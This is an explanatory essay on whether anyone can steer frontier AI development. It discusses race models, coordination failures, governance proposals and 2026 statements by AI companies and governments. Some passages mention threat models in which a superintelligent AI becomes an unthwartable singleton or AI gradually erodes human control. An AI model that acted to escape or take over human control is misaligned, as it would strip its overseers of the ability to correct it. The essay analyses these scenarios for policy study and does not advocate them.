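# Does anyone steer the development of AI?

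## What it would mean for someone to steer AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, do this work. They depend on chips that other companies design and make, on investors' money, and on laws that differ between countries. Many people who warn about the technology, and some who build it, say that nobody controls where it is going. Others say that a few companies or governments could change its course but choose not to. Still others say that control exists but is divided among so many parties that none can do much with its share.

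An outsider might say the question behind this disagreement is who could slow or change AI's development if the world wanted that. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as slowing or changing it.

### A test of steering

Steering AI means changing the speed, direction or outcome of its development in a way one intended, by enough and for long enough to matter. An actor steers if the next few years would go differently with its action than without it, and the difference is the one it wanted. A company that cancels a model it could no longer afford to train isn't steering, even if it presents the decision as responsible, because the model would not have been trained anyway.

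For the histories to come apart in the intended way, four conditions have to hold:

1. Knowledge: the actor can see what is happening.
2. Means: it has some way of changing it.
3. Timing: it can act before the moment passes.
4. Durability: the change survives the reactions of everyone else.

A central bank setting interest rates usually meets all four conditions. Its economists see data on prices, wages and employment, though a few weeks late and with errors. It acts by changing the rate at which commercial banks borrow from it and hold deposits with it. Timing is difficult because a rate change can take a year or more to affect prices, so the bank has to act on forecasts. It is strong on durability because commercial banks respond to a higher rate by charging their own customers more, which extends the policy's effect, and none of them can issue the same currency at the old rate.

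The same tool can fail in a different setting. On 16 September 1992 the British government was trying to keep the pound within a fixed band against other European currencies. The government, which set the Bank of England's interest rate at the time, raised it from 10 to 12 per cent and announced a further rise to 15. It could see the problem, had a tool and used it within hours. Currency traders kept selling pounds, and Britain left the arrangement that evening. Durability depends on who else can respond, and much of the argument about AI concerns this condition.

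The example also shows that an actor can steer while controlling little. A central bank can move one variable fairly reliably, which is enough to make its decisions matter even though it does not choose which firms open or who gets rich.

### Influence, vetoes and the things one might steer

Influence is weaker than steering because it only requires making some difference to AI development, whether or not the result is the one intended. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had more influence over a technology than almost any other private person has had, but he had no means of directing its development. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, recounts how Szilard tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish. He and Albert Einstein also wrote a letter that helped persuade Franklin Roosevelt's government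 to take the danger seriously, and the government responded with the Manhattan Project. Szilard then argued unsuccessfully for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area. After the war, many of the project's scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but they also failed to get it.

A veto is the power to stop a particular project, release or sale without the power to set the overall direction of AI development. A county that refuses permission for a data centre has a veto, but if the developer builds in the next county instead, the refusal changes only the data centre's location. A veto comes closer to steering when the blocked party can't find a substitute, which is why control over scarce chips attracts much more attention than control over building plots.

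Whether someone can steer AI also depends on what they want to change. They might want to decide whether anyone builds a given system, how quickly its successors follow, what kind of system it is (such as a narrow tool for designing proteins or a general agent that can act on its own), or who gains from it. An actor with power over one of these may not have power over another. For example, a legislature can tax AI companies' profits heavily but have no say in when they train their next models.

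Public debate tends to reduce these to a single question of more or less technology. Genus and Stirling, two scholars of innovation policy, make this complaint about the European Union in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They say its policies tend to treat innovation as good in general, whatever kind it is and whatever alternatives it rules out. Even efforts at "responsible innovation", they warn, can end up deciding how to carry out a path that powerful interests have already chosen. They think the choice of path is what deserves attention. Asking only whether AI could go more slowly leaves out that choice.

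### A single decision-maker, and a world without one

A singleton would come close to passing the test by definition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

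Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. A moral code could also be a singleton, without a central authority, if it were detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it, and can detect and punish breaches, the holdouts may find it in their own interest to join. A singleton could also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so it need not run everyone's life. Every kind of singleton would be able to solve global coordination problems, and the first one Bostrom lists is how to avoid dangerous arms races.

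The drawback of a singleton is that nothing outside it can correct it if it goes bad. When a single state ruins its economy, by contrast, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and ideas from better-run places filter in. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. His claim is about the very long run, and this trend is weak evidence for it.

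Bostrom's 2019 paper calls the world's present state the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. First, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop individuals or small groups on their own territory from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

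Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

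Bostrom's hypothesis begins with "if technological development continues", so it describes what would happen if nobody stopped or redirected development, and doesn't show that nobody could. His nuclear example is more useful on the question of steering. He imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed only glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government that banned nuclear physics would have had to close university departments, the idle staff and students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have discovered how to make the bomb on their own. In fact, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties and anti-proliferation efforts.

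So the same semi-anarchic world that restrained a technology requiring rare material would probably have failed to restrain a version that didn't require it. The absence of a singleton did not determine whether that technology could be restrained, and it doesn't determine whether AI can be. A global governor for AI, meaning a body able to set rules that all frontier developers obey, would need authority over only one industry, much less than Bostrom's agency has. Even without such a body, the prospects for restraining AI would depend greatly on how scarce its ingredients are.

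### Does technology set its own course?

Unlike the semi-anarchic condition, which is a fact about political institutions, technological determinism is a claim about technology itself. It holds that technology develops by its own logic, and that societies adapt to it more than they direct it. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes a strong form from a weak one, drawing on a 2015 paper by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the strong form, technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum has the larger influence. People can hold either view without naming it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* gives the example of US senator Bernie Sanders, who never uses the term in his October 2025 video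 lecture "AI could wipe out the working class".

Historians have mostly been skeptical of the idea that technology develops outside human control. According to the MIT STS Program's (1994) summary of a collection of essays on the subject, those who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally conclude that they are social products, open to democratic control. Jedlička agrees and borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People make one choice when they invent a technology and another when they adopt it.

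In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, agreed that technology merely opens the door and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". When a new technology appears, many groups are free to ignore it. But once one group uses it in a way that gives it an advantage, the others must either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Every group makes a choice, but the result looks much as it would if the technology had determined it.

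This argument for determinism is better than the usual ones because it doesn't need technology to have a mysterious inner logic. It also reduces the disagreement with the historians. Someone who studies one laboratory or ministry over ten years will find many decisions, but over a century of rivalry between states, the groups that declined a decisive weapon may not have survived. Jedlička's main historical case is the change from muzzle-loading firearms to weapons of mass destruction between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, which he uses to show that society shaped technology as much as technology shaped society. Governments did pay for those weapons and reward the scientists who made them, but largely because they were competing with other governments, which is the mechanism Dafoe describes.

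Jedlička is more convincing when he says that forecasts of AI's future often leave out resistance. He examines two scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control, and finds that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse and nobody organises, objects or reverses course. He is right that this is implausible. Organised opposition is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that any of the opponents could get the outcome they want.

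Dafoe's mechanism works only if the technology gives its adopters a real advantage, rivals can turn that advantage into pressure, and no agreement or higher authority holds them back. Where one of these conditions is missing, people can go on refusing the technology. In terms of the test, Dafoe claims that actors often have the means to refuse a technology but that their refusal does not last. The central issue in the case that no one steers AI is whether AI companies and their governments are in this position.

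### Too early to know, too late to change

Competition can keep a decision from lasting, but even a singleton would face the problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Marvin Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), to avoid a technology's harmful effects, someone has to know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, people can change it easily but know too little about the harm to justify doing so. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

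Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but none of them could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge responded to this problem by giving up on prediction and looking for ways to keep technologies changeable, though people often cite the problem as a reason for despair. His main recommendation was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and easily and undo it without much loss. Genus and Stirling list other remedies of his that later writers have neglected, including keeping several technical options open, limiting how far other things come to depend on the technology, and avoiding reliance on a few very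 large units. By this standard, publishing a powerful AI model's trained parameters without knowing the consequences is a poor decision, whatever its other merits, because nobody can recall the copies.

Croy finds a problem with the remedy. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and to decide how much to spend, a developer needs some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge says nobody knows that in the early days. Croy adds that when time is short, as in a rush to be first to market, a less flexible course can be more reasonable. If so, developers will be least willing to pay for correctability where competition is fiercest.

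He replies that with most technologies, people are somewhere between ignorance and hindsight. An engineer in 1990 could foresee the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the car. This seems right, and it fits AI fairly well. Models are released in a series of versions, and observers can learn something about the next version from each one. But withdrawing the models gets harder every year as businesses build on them. The dilemma then becomes a practical question of whether people learn about AI faster than they come to depend on it.

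### The actors

Jedlička describes leading AI research as under the control of the "Magnificent Seven" American technology companies and a handful of others, with banks, venture capital, research organisations and government agencies behind them. That grouping follows stock-market fame more than function. Sorted by what they do, the main actors in 2026 are these:

- In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train frontier models and decide when, and to whom, to release them.
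- In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu train the leading models, and they publish the trained parameters of many of them, so that anyone with the hardware can run them.
- Nvidia designs most of the chips for this work, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs.
- Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle build data centres and rent out computing power.
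- Washington licenses exports of advanced chips, funds research, buys AI systems for the armed forces and makes federal law.
- Beijing puts state money into AI research, partly for military ends, and regulates the AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public.
- Brussels writes and helps to enforce the European Union's AI Act, which applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU as well as to European ones.
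- Investors, from venture funds and banks to ordinary shareholders, supply the capital, and some of them hold board seats or voting rights.

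## The case that no one steers

None of these actors has authority over all the others. People who conclude that nobody steers AI usually start from the general observation that large groups seldom manage to act together, even when nearly all their members want the same thing.

The economist Robin Hanson makes this case in a short blog post, *No One Rules The World*. By the time he wrote it, he had given 79 talks about *The Age of Em*, his book on a future economy of human minds copied into computers. Listeners kept asking how that future could happen if most people today wouldn't want it. Hanson thinks they were treating social outcomes as a weighted average of individual wishes. When he asked how public dislike would prevent an outcome, the most common answer was revolution. But revolutions are rare, many fail, and some succeed without achieving their aims. Majorities also dislike many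 features of the present world. Hanson suspects that people overlook this when they think about the far future because they know so little about it that its choices look simpler than today's.

He argues that coordination is hard partly because most people only dimly understand their options. Even when they do, acting together takes large organisations, which he describes as often "weak, random, expensive, and out of control". Acting alone for one's own ends is easier, but the combined result can be one that most people dislike. He thinks this is especially true of technology, since new technologies have so far mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted them enough, whatever everyone else thought.

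His remark about organisations answers the obvious suggestion of setting up a body to do the coordinating. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in an essay for Just Security, recounts a history that fits this remark. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit so that the need for a financial return wouldn't constrain its work. Just over three years later, it adopted a "capped-profit" structure so that it could spend more on computing power and staff. Its leaders chose this change, so someone was in charge. But the company's founding purpose didn't restrain them once they wanted more money than a non-profit could raise.

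Hanson's claim about technology is weaker than it first looks. He qualifies it with "mostly", and states have held some technologies back, at least for a time. The claim also applies best to inventions that many people can afford to build, because if thousands of workshops can build something, one of them probably will. Only a few companies can pay for a frontier model, so in this case "someone somewhere" has to be one of them.

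### Results that nobody chose

Hanson explains why people fail to stop things they dislike. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) tries to explain why people also do things they dislike. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, takes his title from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever makes civilisation go wrong. His most extreme case is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate the rules, but each obeys because they expect the others to enforce them.

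His realistic cases are what he calls multipolar traps. Several parties compete for something, and each can gain an advantage by giving up something else they value. Once some do, the rest have to follow, as in Dafoe's account of new technologies. Alexander adds that the parties end up ranked roughly as before, but all have lost what they gave up. Military spending is one of his examples. Every country would be better off if none had an army, but no country can safely disarm alone. In AI development, developers would give up time for safety work.

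If competition works this way, it is odd that life hasn't already sunk to bare survival. Alexander credits four restraints:

- Resources are sometimes so plentiful that competitors can afford to waste them.
- Human bodies have limits, so even a cruel employer has to let workers eat and sleep.
- Competition often rewards serving people, as when a company has to please its customers.
- Governments, customs and other institutions coordinate people's behaviour.

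He expects technology to weaken the first three. A robot doesn't sleep, for example, and a company staffed by robots doesn't have to attract workers. That leaves coordination, which he doubts will be strong enough. His own hope is that people build a superintelligent AI that shares human values and can suppress the competition for good, which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. (Some accelerationists, who want AI sooner, see the same competition as a reason to stop resisting.)

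The idea that people can produce an outcome without planning it is much older than either writer. In the eighteenth century, Adam Ferguson observed in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that people trying to remove some inconvenience or gain some nearby advantage end up with institutions that none of them planned, which he called "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". According to the Online Library of Liberty's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson*, this observation led the economist Friedrich Hayek to his notion of spontaneous order. Language was one of Hayek's examples. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, he says that people once believed some genius had invented language, but that everyone now recognises that it evolved without anyone foreseeing the result.

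In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), Hayek complained that European thought had inherited from the Greeks a misleading division of everything into the natural and the artificial. Arguments about AI often make a similar division, claiming either that technology has a logic of its own or that somebody must be planning its development. Neither description fits AI development very well, because people decide on every chip order, hire and release, but nobody decides on the overall pace that results.

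Hayek admired many unplanned orders, while Alexander focuses on those that hurt everybody. Both can be right, since knowing that nobody planned an order is little help in judging whether it is good.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Several companies in at least two rival countries are building frontier AI, and no institution has authority over all of them. (Fact)
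2. These companies and their governments expect to gain a great deal from leading, and they fear falling behind. (Fact)
3. Large groups with conflicting interests usually coordinate late or not at all. (Fact, as a rough generalisation from history)
4. A developer that slows down alone will lose its place to others, who will build much the same systems. (Prediction)
5. Governments with power over developers will hesitate to use it, for fear of losing ground to other countries. (Prediction)
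6. Rival states and companies will not agree on common limits, and enforce them, while it still matters. (Prediction)
7. Therefore, there is no effective global governor of frontier AI.

The first premise is enough to conclude that no one steers AI development today. But most people who hold this view mean the stronger claim that no such governor will appear in time, which depends on the predictions.

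### A race between two teams

Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping one's own development without a promise that rivals will do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a precise version of the prediction that it fails. The paper models teams competing to build the first powerful AI in a race dynamic, where each competitor takes risks it would rather avoid because it expects the others to take them.

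Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is the team's enmity toward its rivals, which ranges from 0, if it doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

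Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To do so it must cut its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and the option is worth just under s − D.

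Overtaking is worthwhile for the follower if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without the follower overtaking it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team's safety and apply it to any number of teams, with D as the gap between the first and second teams.

Suppose the leader is ahead by D = 0.1, a tenth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If e = 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.2. If it chose 0.3, the follower could win with safety of almost 0.2, which it prefers to the 0.15 it would get by standing aside. At 0.2, both options are worth 0.1 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake. If e falls to 0.1, the leader can take every precaution.

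| Leader's lead (D) | Rival's enmity (e) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

So the leader has some room to steer. Up to a maximum, that room grows in proportion to its lead and shrinks as its rivals become more hostile. The e in the derivation measures how much the follower dreads the leader's victory, so the leader's own good intentions add no safety. A leader could gain room by convincing its rivals that they would share in the benefits of its victory, even if its lead stayed the same.

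Adding teams increases the risk of disaster here, because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. If capabilities vary over the same range as precautions (from 0 to 1) and enmity is at its maximum, the paper's formula gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

In the model, more information also raises the risk of disaster. If the two teams are still maximally hostile but their capabilities vary twice as widely, both choose complete safety when neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent when both know both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a reason to cut corners on safety. This is a problem for the view that steering begins with seeing what is happening, although Armstrong and colleagues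 also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

These figures only illustrate how the model works, since nobody has measured D or e for OpenAI or DeepSeek. The model shows that sensible teams could end up in a dangerous race without anyone wanting a disaster, but it doesn't show whether real teams resemble the ones it describes.

A more recent model is bleaker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work. A disaster caused by AGI would hurt winners and losers alike, so the paper argues that the risk doesn't affect a player's choice between deploying first and letting a rival do so, however large the catastrophe. The players then race as if the risk weren't there. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster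 also hurts everyone, but the player who is behind sometimes holds back, because overtaking means cutting corners, which makes disaster more likely. That restraint disappears if disaster is equally likely whoever deploys. But safety work would then be pointless too, which few people in the field believe, so the older model seems the better guide.

### Governments, and the fight for the wheel

A government can impose a limit that no company in a race would choose. Chesterman gives three reasons why governments mostly haven't. Power over AI has moved from public bodies to companies, most states worry that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and global institutions are bad at solving collective problems, as the climate crisis shows.

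His figures on the first point are now a few years old. In 2014 universities released most machine-learning models. By 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone. About 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates were going into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier.

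Chesterman argues that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in using that leverage, and vice versa, which he calls the tragedy of AI governance. This lets each actor say that another must go first. Companies can change how they build models but profit from building them quickly. Most countries would have to live with rules made elsewhere, so it is rational for them to wait. Large states have the tools to intervene, but they fear exposing their people to harm if they do too little and losing the industry if they do too much.

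Chesterman's own evidence suggests that this hesitation is partly a choice. Between 2020 and 2023 the Chinese government cracked down on its technology companies, wiping trillions of dollars off their market value, and Alibaba was split into six. Beijing accepted the loss, but Chesterman thinks Washington or Brussels might not. The EU's AI Act was still a draft when he wrote. Brussels has since made it law despite the fear of driving companies away, though the Act doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

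In 2021 Chesterman proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear energy in return for a promise not to make weapons. One serious obstacle he sees is that international organisations rarely give companies a seat, although companies are the main actors in AI. Another is that governments negotiated the IAEA with the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki still fresh, and AI had caused nothing comparable when he wrote. If states cooperate only after a disaster, they will act when, by Collingridge's reasoning, change has become slow and expensive.

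If one government or company tried to take control of AI development before the others did, the attempt could itself be the danger. Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, calls this the "steering wheel problem" in *Who's Driving?* (2025). Passengers who fight over the wheel can crash the car before it reaches any destination. Similarly, a state that believed, even wrongly, that a rival was close to AGI might attack first. This harm could come before anyone has built AGI, whereas in the race model the harm comes only from a finished AI.

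Young doesn't think the fight is inevitable, and proposes a consortium of developers to prevent it. Members would register their plans before any major training run and share their trained models with one another. A member would lose access within 72 hours of a confirmed breach of the rules, with no political bargaining. Young argues that cooperation can last if members learn much more together than alone, inspections are affordable, and punishments are severe.

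The proof of this is only a sketch, and it has a gap. It relies on a theorem about games in which all the players can see one another's moves, but Young assumes elsewhere that audits fail to catch a cheating developer one time in five. Young also admits that a developer might hide a small training run, that American and Chinese blocs might form separate consortia, and that newcomers might never join. The claim that cooperation would hold depends on the proof, though the warning about the fight for control does not.

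### From "no one does" to "no one can"

The case that no one steers AI is much stronger as a claim about single actors than as a claim about groups. Even if nobody steers AI, it doesn't follow that nobody can. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, no citizen can end the system alone, but the citizens could end it together if they all agreed to stop on a certain day and believed one another.

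The dialogue *Meditations on Mot* invents a second demon, Mot, to stand for lack of technology. People can't yet upload their minds to computers because the science is hard and nobody has done the work, not because a force like Mot is preventing it. One speaker asks why the same objection doesn't apply to blaming Moloch. I think it largely does, since people may lack an agreement only because nobody has yet built the means to reach one.

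The race model can't settle whether agreements would work, because Armstrong and colleagues leave them out. In the model, teams choose once, make no promises, and face no one who could punish them for breaking an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues don't treat the result as inevitable either. They recommend building trust between teams, merging projects, favouring lines of research in which cutting corners gains little, and agreeing to move away from the dangerous equilibrium. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same competition between companies and calls global coordination the only solution, so it presumably treats coordination as possible.

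Players may also choose differently when the race has many rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In any single round, the unsafe choice has the higher payoff whatever the other player does, but unsafe choices raise the chance that the eventual winner suffers a setback. In the evolutionary model by Domingos and Han that the paper uses as its theoretical benchmark, the most common strategy depends on the maximum risk of a setback. At 10 per cent, it is to play unsafe every time. At 60 per cent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the other player, and at 90 per cent, it is to start safe and then copy.

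Restraint of this kind is possible only if players can see what the other did in the last round and there will be another round. The setback in this game also falls on the winner, who therefore has a selfish reason to be careful. A disaster shared by everyone might not provide that reason. So far AI models have come in a long series, which resembles the repeated game. If one system gave its owner a permanent advantage, the single race would be the better comparison.

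People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. It argues that racing increases several risks, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, holding back can be in a country's own interest, and the race continues partly because governments misjudge the payoffs. They can act on that misjudgment for years, but evidence and argument can correct it, whereas they can't resolve a true prisoner's dilemma.

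*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a more optimistic reply to Alexander, helps less. It contends that he assumes people are completely selfish, and that making them 95 per cent selfish would go a long way towards a happier ending. That may hold for many of his examples, but in the race model, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.95 raises the safety that a leader with a lead of 0.1 can maintain from 0.1 to only about 0.105. Rivals in a close race would have to become much friendlier to make it much safer.

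Finally, a process that nobody designed can still have powerful participants. Nobody designed Turkish, but in 1928 the Turkish government replaced the language's Arabic script with a Latin alphabet, and newspapers had to switch within months. In the race model, the leader chooses how safe the first AI will be, up to the limit that its lead allows, and the follower could raise that limit by making a believable promise not to overtake.

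## The case that a few actors could steer and choose not to

Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models. This weakened Hanson's argument and supports the opposite case. If so few people do this work, a few people could slow it down, and those who say they can't may not want to.

Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to Barack Obama, gives the clearest statement of this view in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026). He describes a circle in which AI companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government says that the market will set the pace, and investors keep buying because they believe everything will somehow work out. Companies and the government also say they couldn't stop even if they wanted to, because of the race with China.

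Rhodes calls this powerlessness "an illusion". He lists measures that people have discussed for years, such as standard safety tests before any model's release and mandatory reporting of worrying incidents. If the government won't impose them, he thinks the companies should agree on a pause or a significant slowdown. He accepts that nobody can close Pandora's box and claims only that people could do much more than they are doing.

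### Passing the decision along

The record for 2026 contains most of the circle:

- In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).
- In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.
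- On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation, in an essay that Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* describes.
- On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it altogether. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but said that some forms of coordination between companies "will require government support".
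- On 14 September, US Vice President JD Vance asked why the companies were "begging the government to regulate them", a remark that gave TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* its title.
- Within three days of Amodei's essay, Donald Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". He also said, in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins", as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recounts.
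- On 16 September, The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation* carried Vance's advice to the companies from a podcast: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop."

China's state-run *Global Times* treated the proposal as an American attempt to hold the country back, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

These statements fit Rhodes's circle only loosely. Vance told the companies to stop, and IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China. He didn't say that the government was powerless. Trump denied the danger, which is a reason not to act rather than a claim that he couldn't. The companies came closest to claiming that they couldn't act, but they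 said only that they couldn't do enough alone.

Rhodes also complained that Amodei kept issuing warnings without changing course. Ten days earlier, TechRadar had written that the companies set their own release schedules, yet none had named a model it would release later because of its concerns. That has since changed a little. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a 30 November post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. OpenAI had also paused some of its training over the summer.

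### Who gains from the story

Critics suggest several ways powerful people could benefit from claiming to be powerless. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", an arrangement in which people pass blame along until nobody is held responsible. On this account, talking about what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now.

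Money is the more obvious suggested motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". (Anthropic has since listed its shares, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air.) Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes a familiar business strategy in which a company accepts a costly rule and then asks the state to extend it to competitors. The article cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to two groups that favoured bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because bans were good for business. It says that in AI the same person has both motives.

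This evidence is inconclusive because a sincere company would make the same request. A chief executive could want a common rule cynically, to burden his rivals, or out of fear, because his own restraint wouldn't last without one. Even Vance, who rejected the request, said that all their mutual acquaintances described Amodei as earnest, and that it was "not about regulatory capture".

Nor would a proven motive settle the matter. A company can profit from saying that it can't steer AI alone and still be right.

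### Companies as the real power

People who agree that somebody has the power to steer AI disagree about who. *The AI power paradox* (Suleyman 2023), an essay by Mustafa Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, makes the best-known case that technology companies have it. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was then running another AI company, Inflection. The essay describes a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have.

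Outside China, they argue, a handful of companies control what AI models can do, who can use them and where. These companies are also the only ones that understand most of what they are building. So for at least the next few years, the companies' decisions would largely determine AI's course, whatever governments in Washington or Brussels did. They conclude that companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements alongside states.

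One of these authors ran an AI company, which is awkward for Rhodes. He was saying that people like him had the power, though he said it to support giving companies a say in decisions.

Suleyman and Bremmer also raise an objection to their own thesis. The leading companies might keep their advantage, or falling costs and openly published models might let many smaller developers overtake them. "Either way," they write, "the AI revolution will take place outside government." But which one happens matters greatly for steering, because someone could at least try to negotiate with the leading companies, while nobody could negotiate with thousands of small developers.

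A reviewer in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay on AI and international law, compares the technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The reviewer concedes that today's companies may have less economic or military power, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

The rest of the East India Company's history supports the other side. Parliament put the company under a supervisory board in 1784, ended its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and transferred its territories and army to the Crown in 1858. The state that had chartered the company took control of it, even though the company had an army. But this took 74 years, and the last step followed a great rebellion in India. A government that moved that slowly on AI would establish its authority over the companies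 long after they had made the important decisions.

Power over AI may also soon belong to fewer people within each company. Building a frontier model still takes many skilled employees, any of whom can object, leak information or resign. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September over the race towards self-improving AI. Amodei called for a slowdown within days, as the former congressman Adam Kinzinger points out in *AI Could Be Dangerous. I Am Just As Wary Of The Tech CEOs*. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation prompted the call, but Coxon could draw that much attention only because he had worked at Anthropic.

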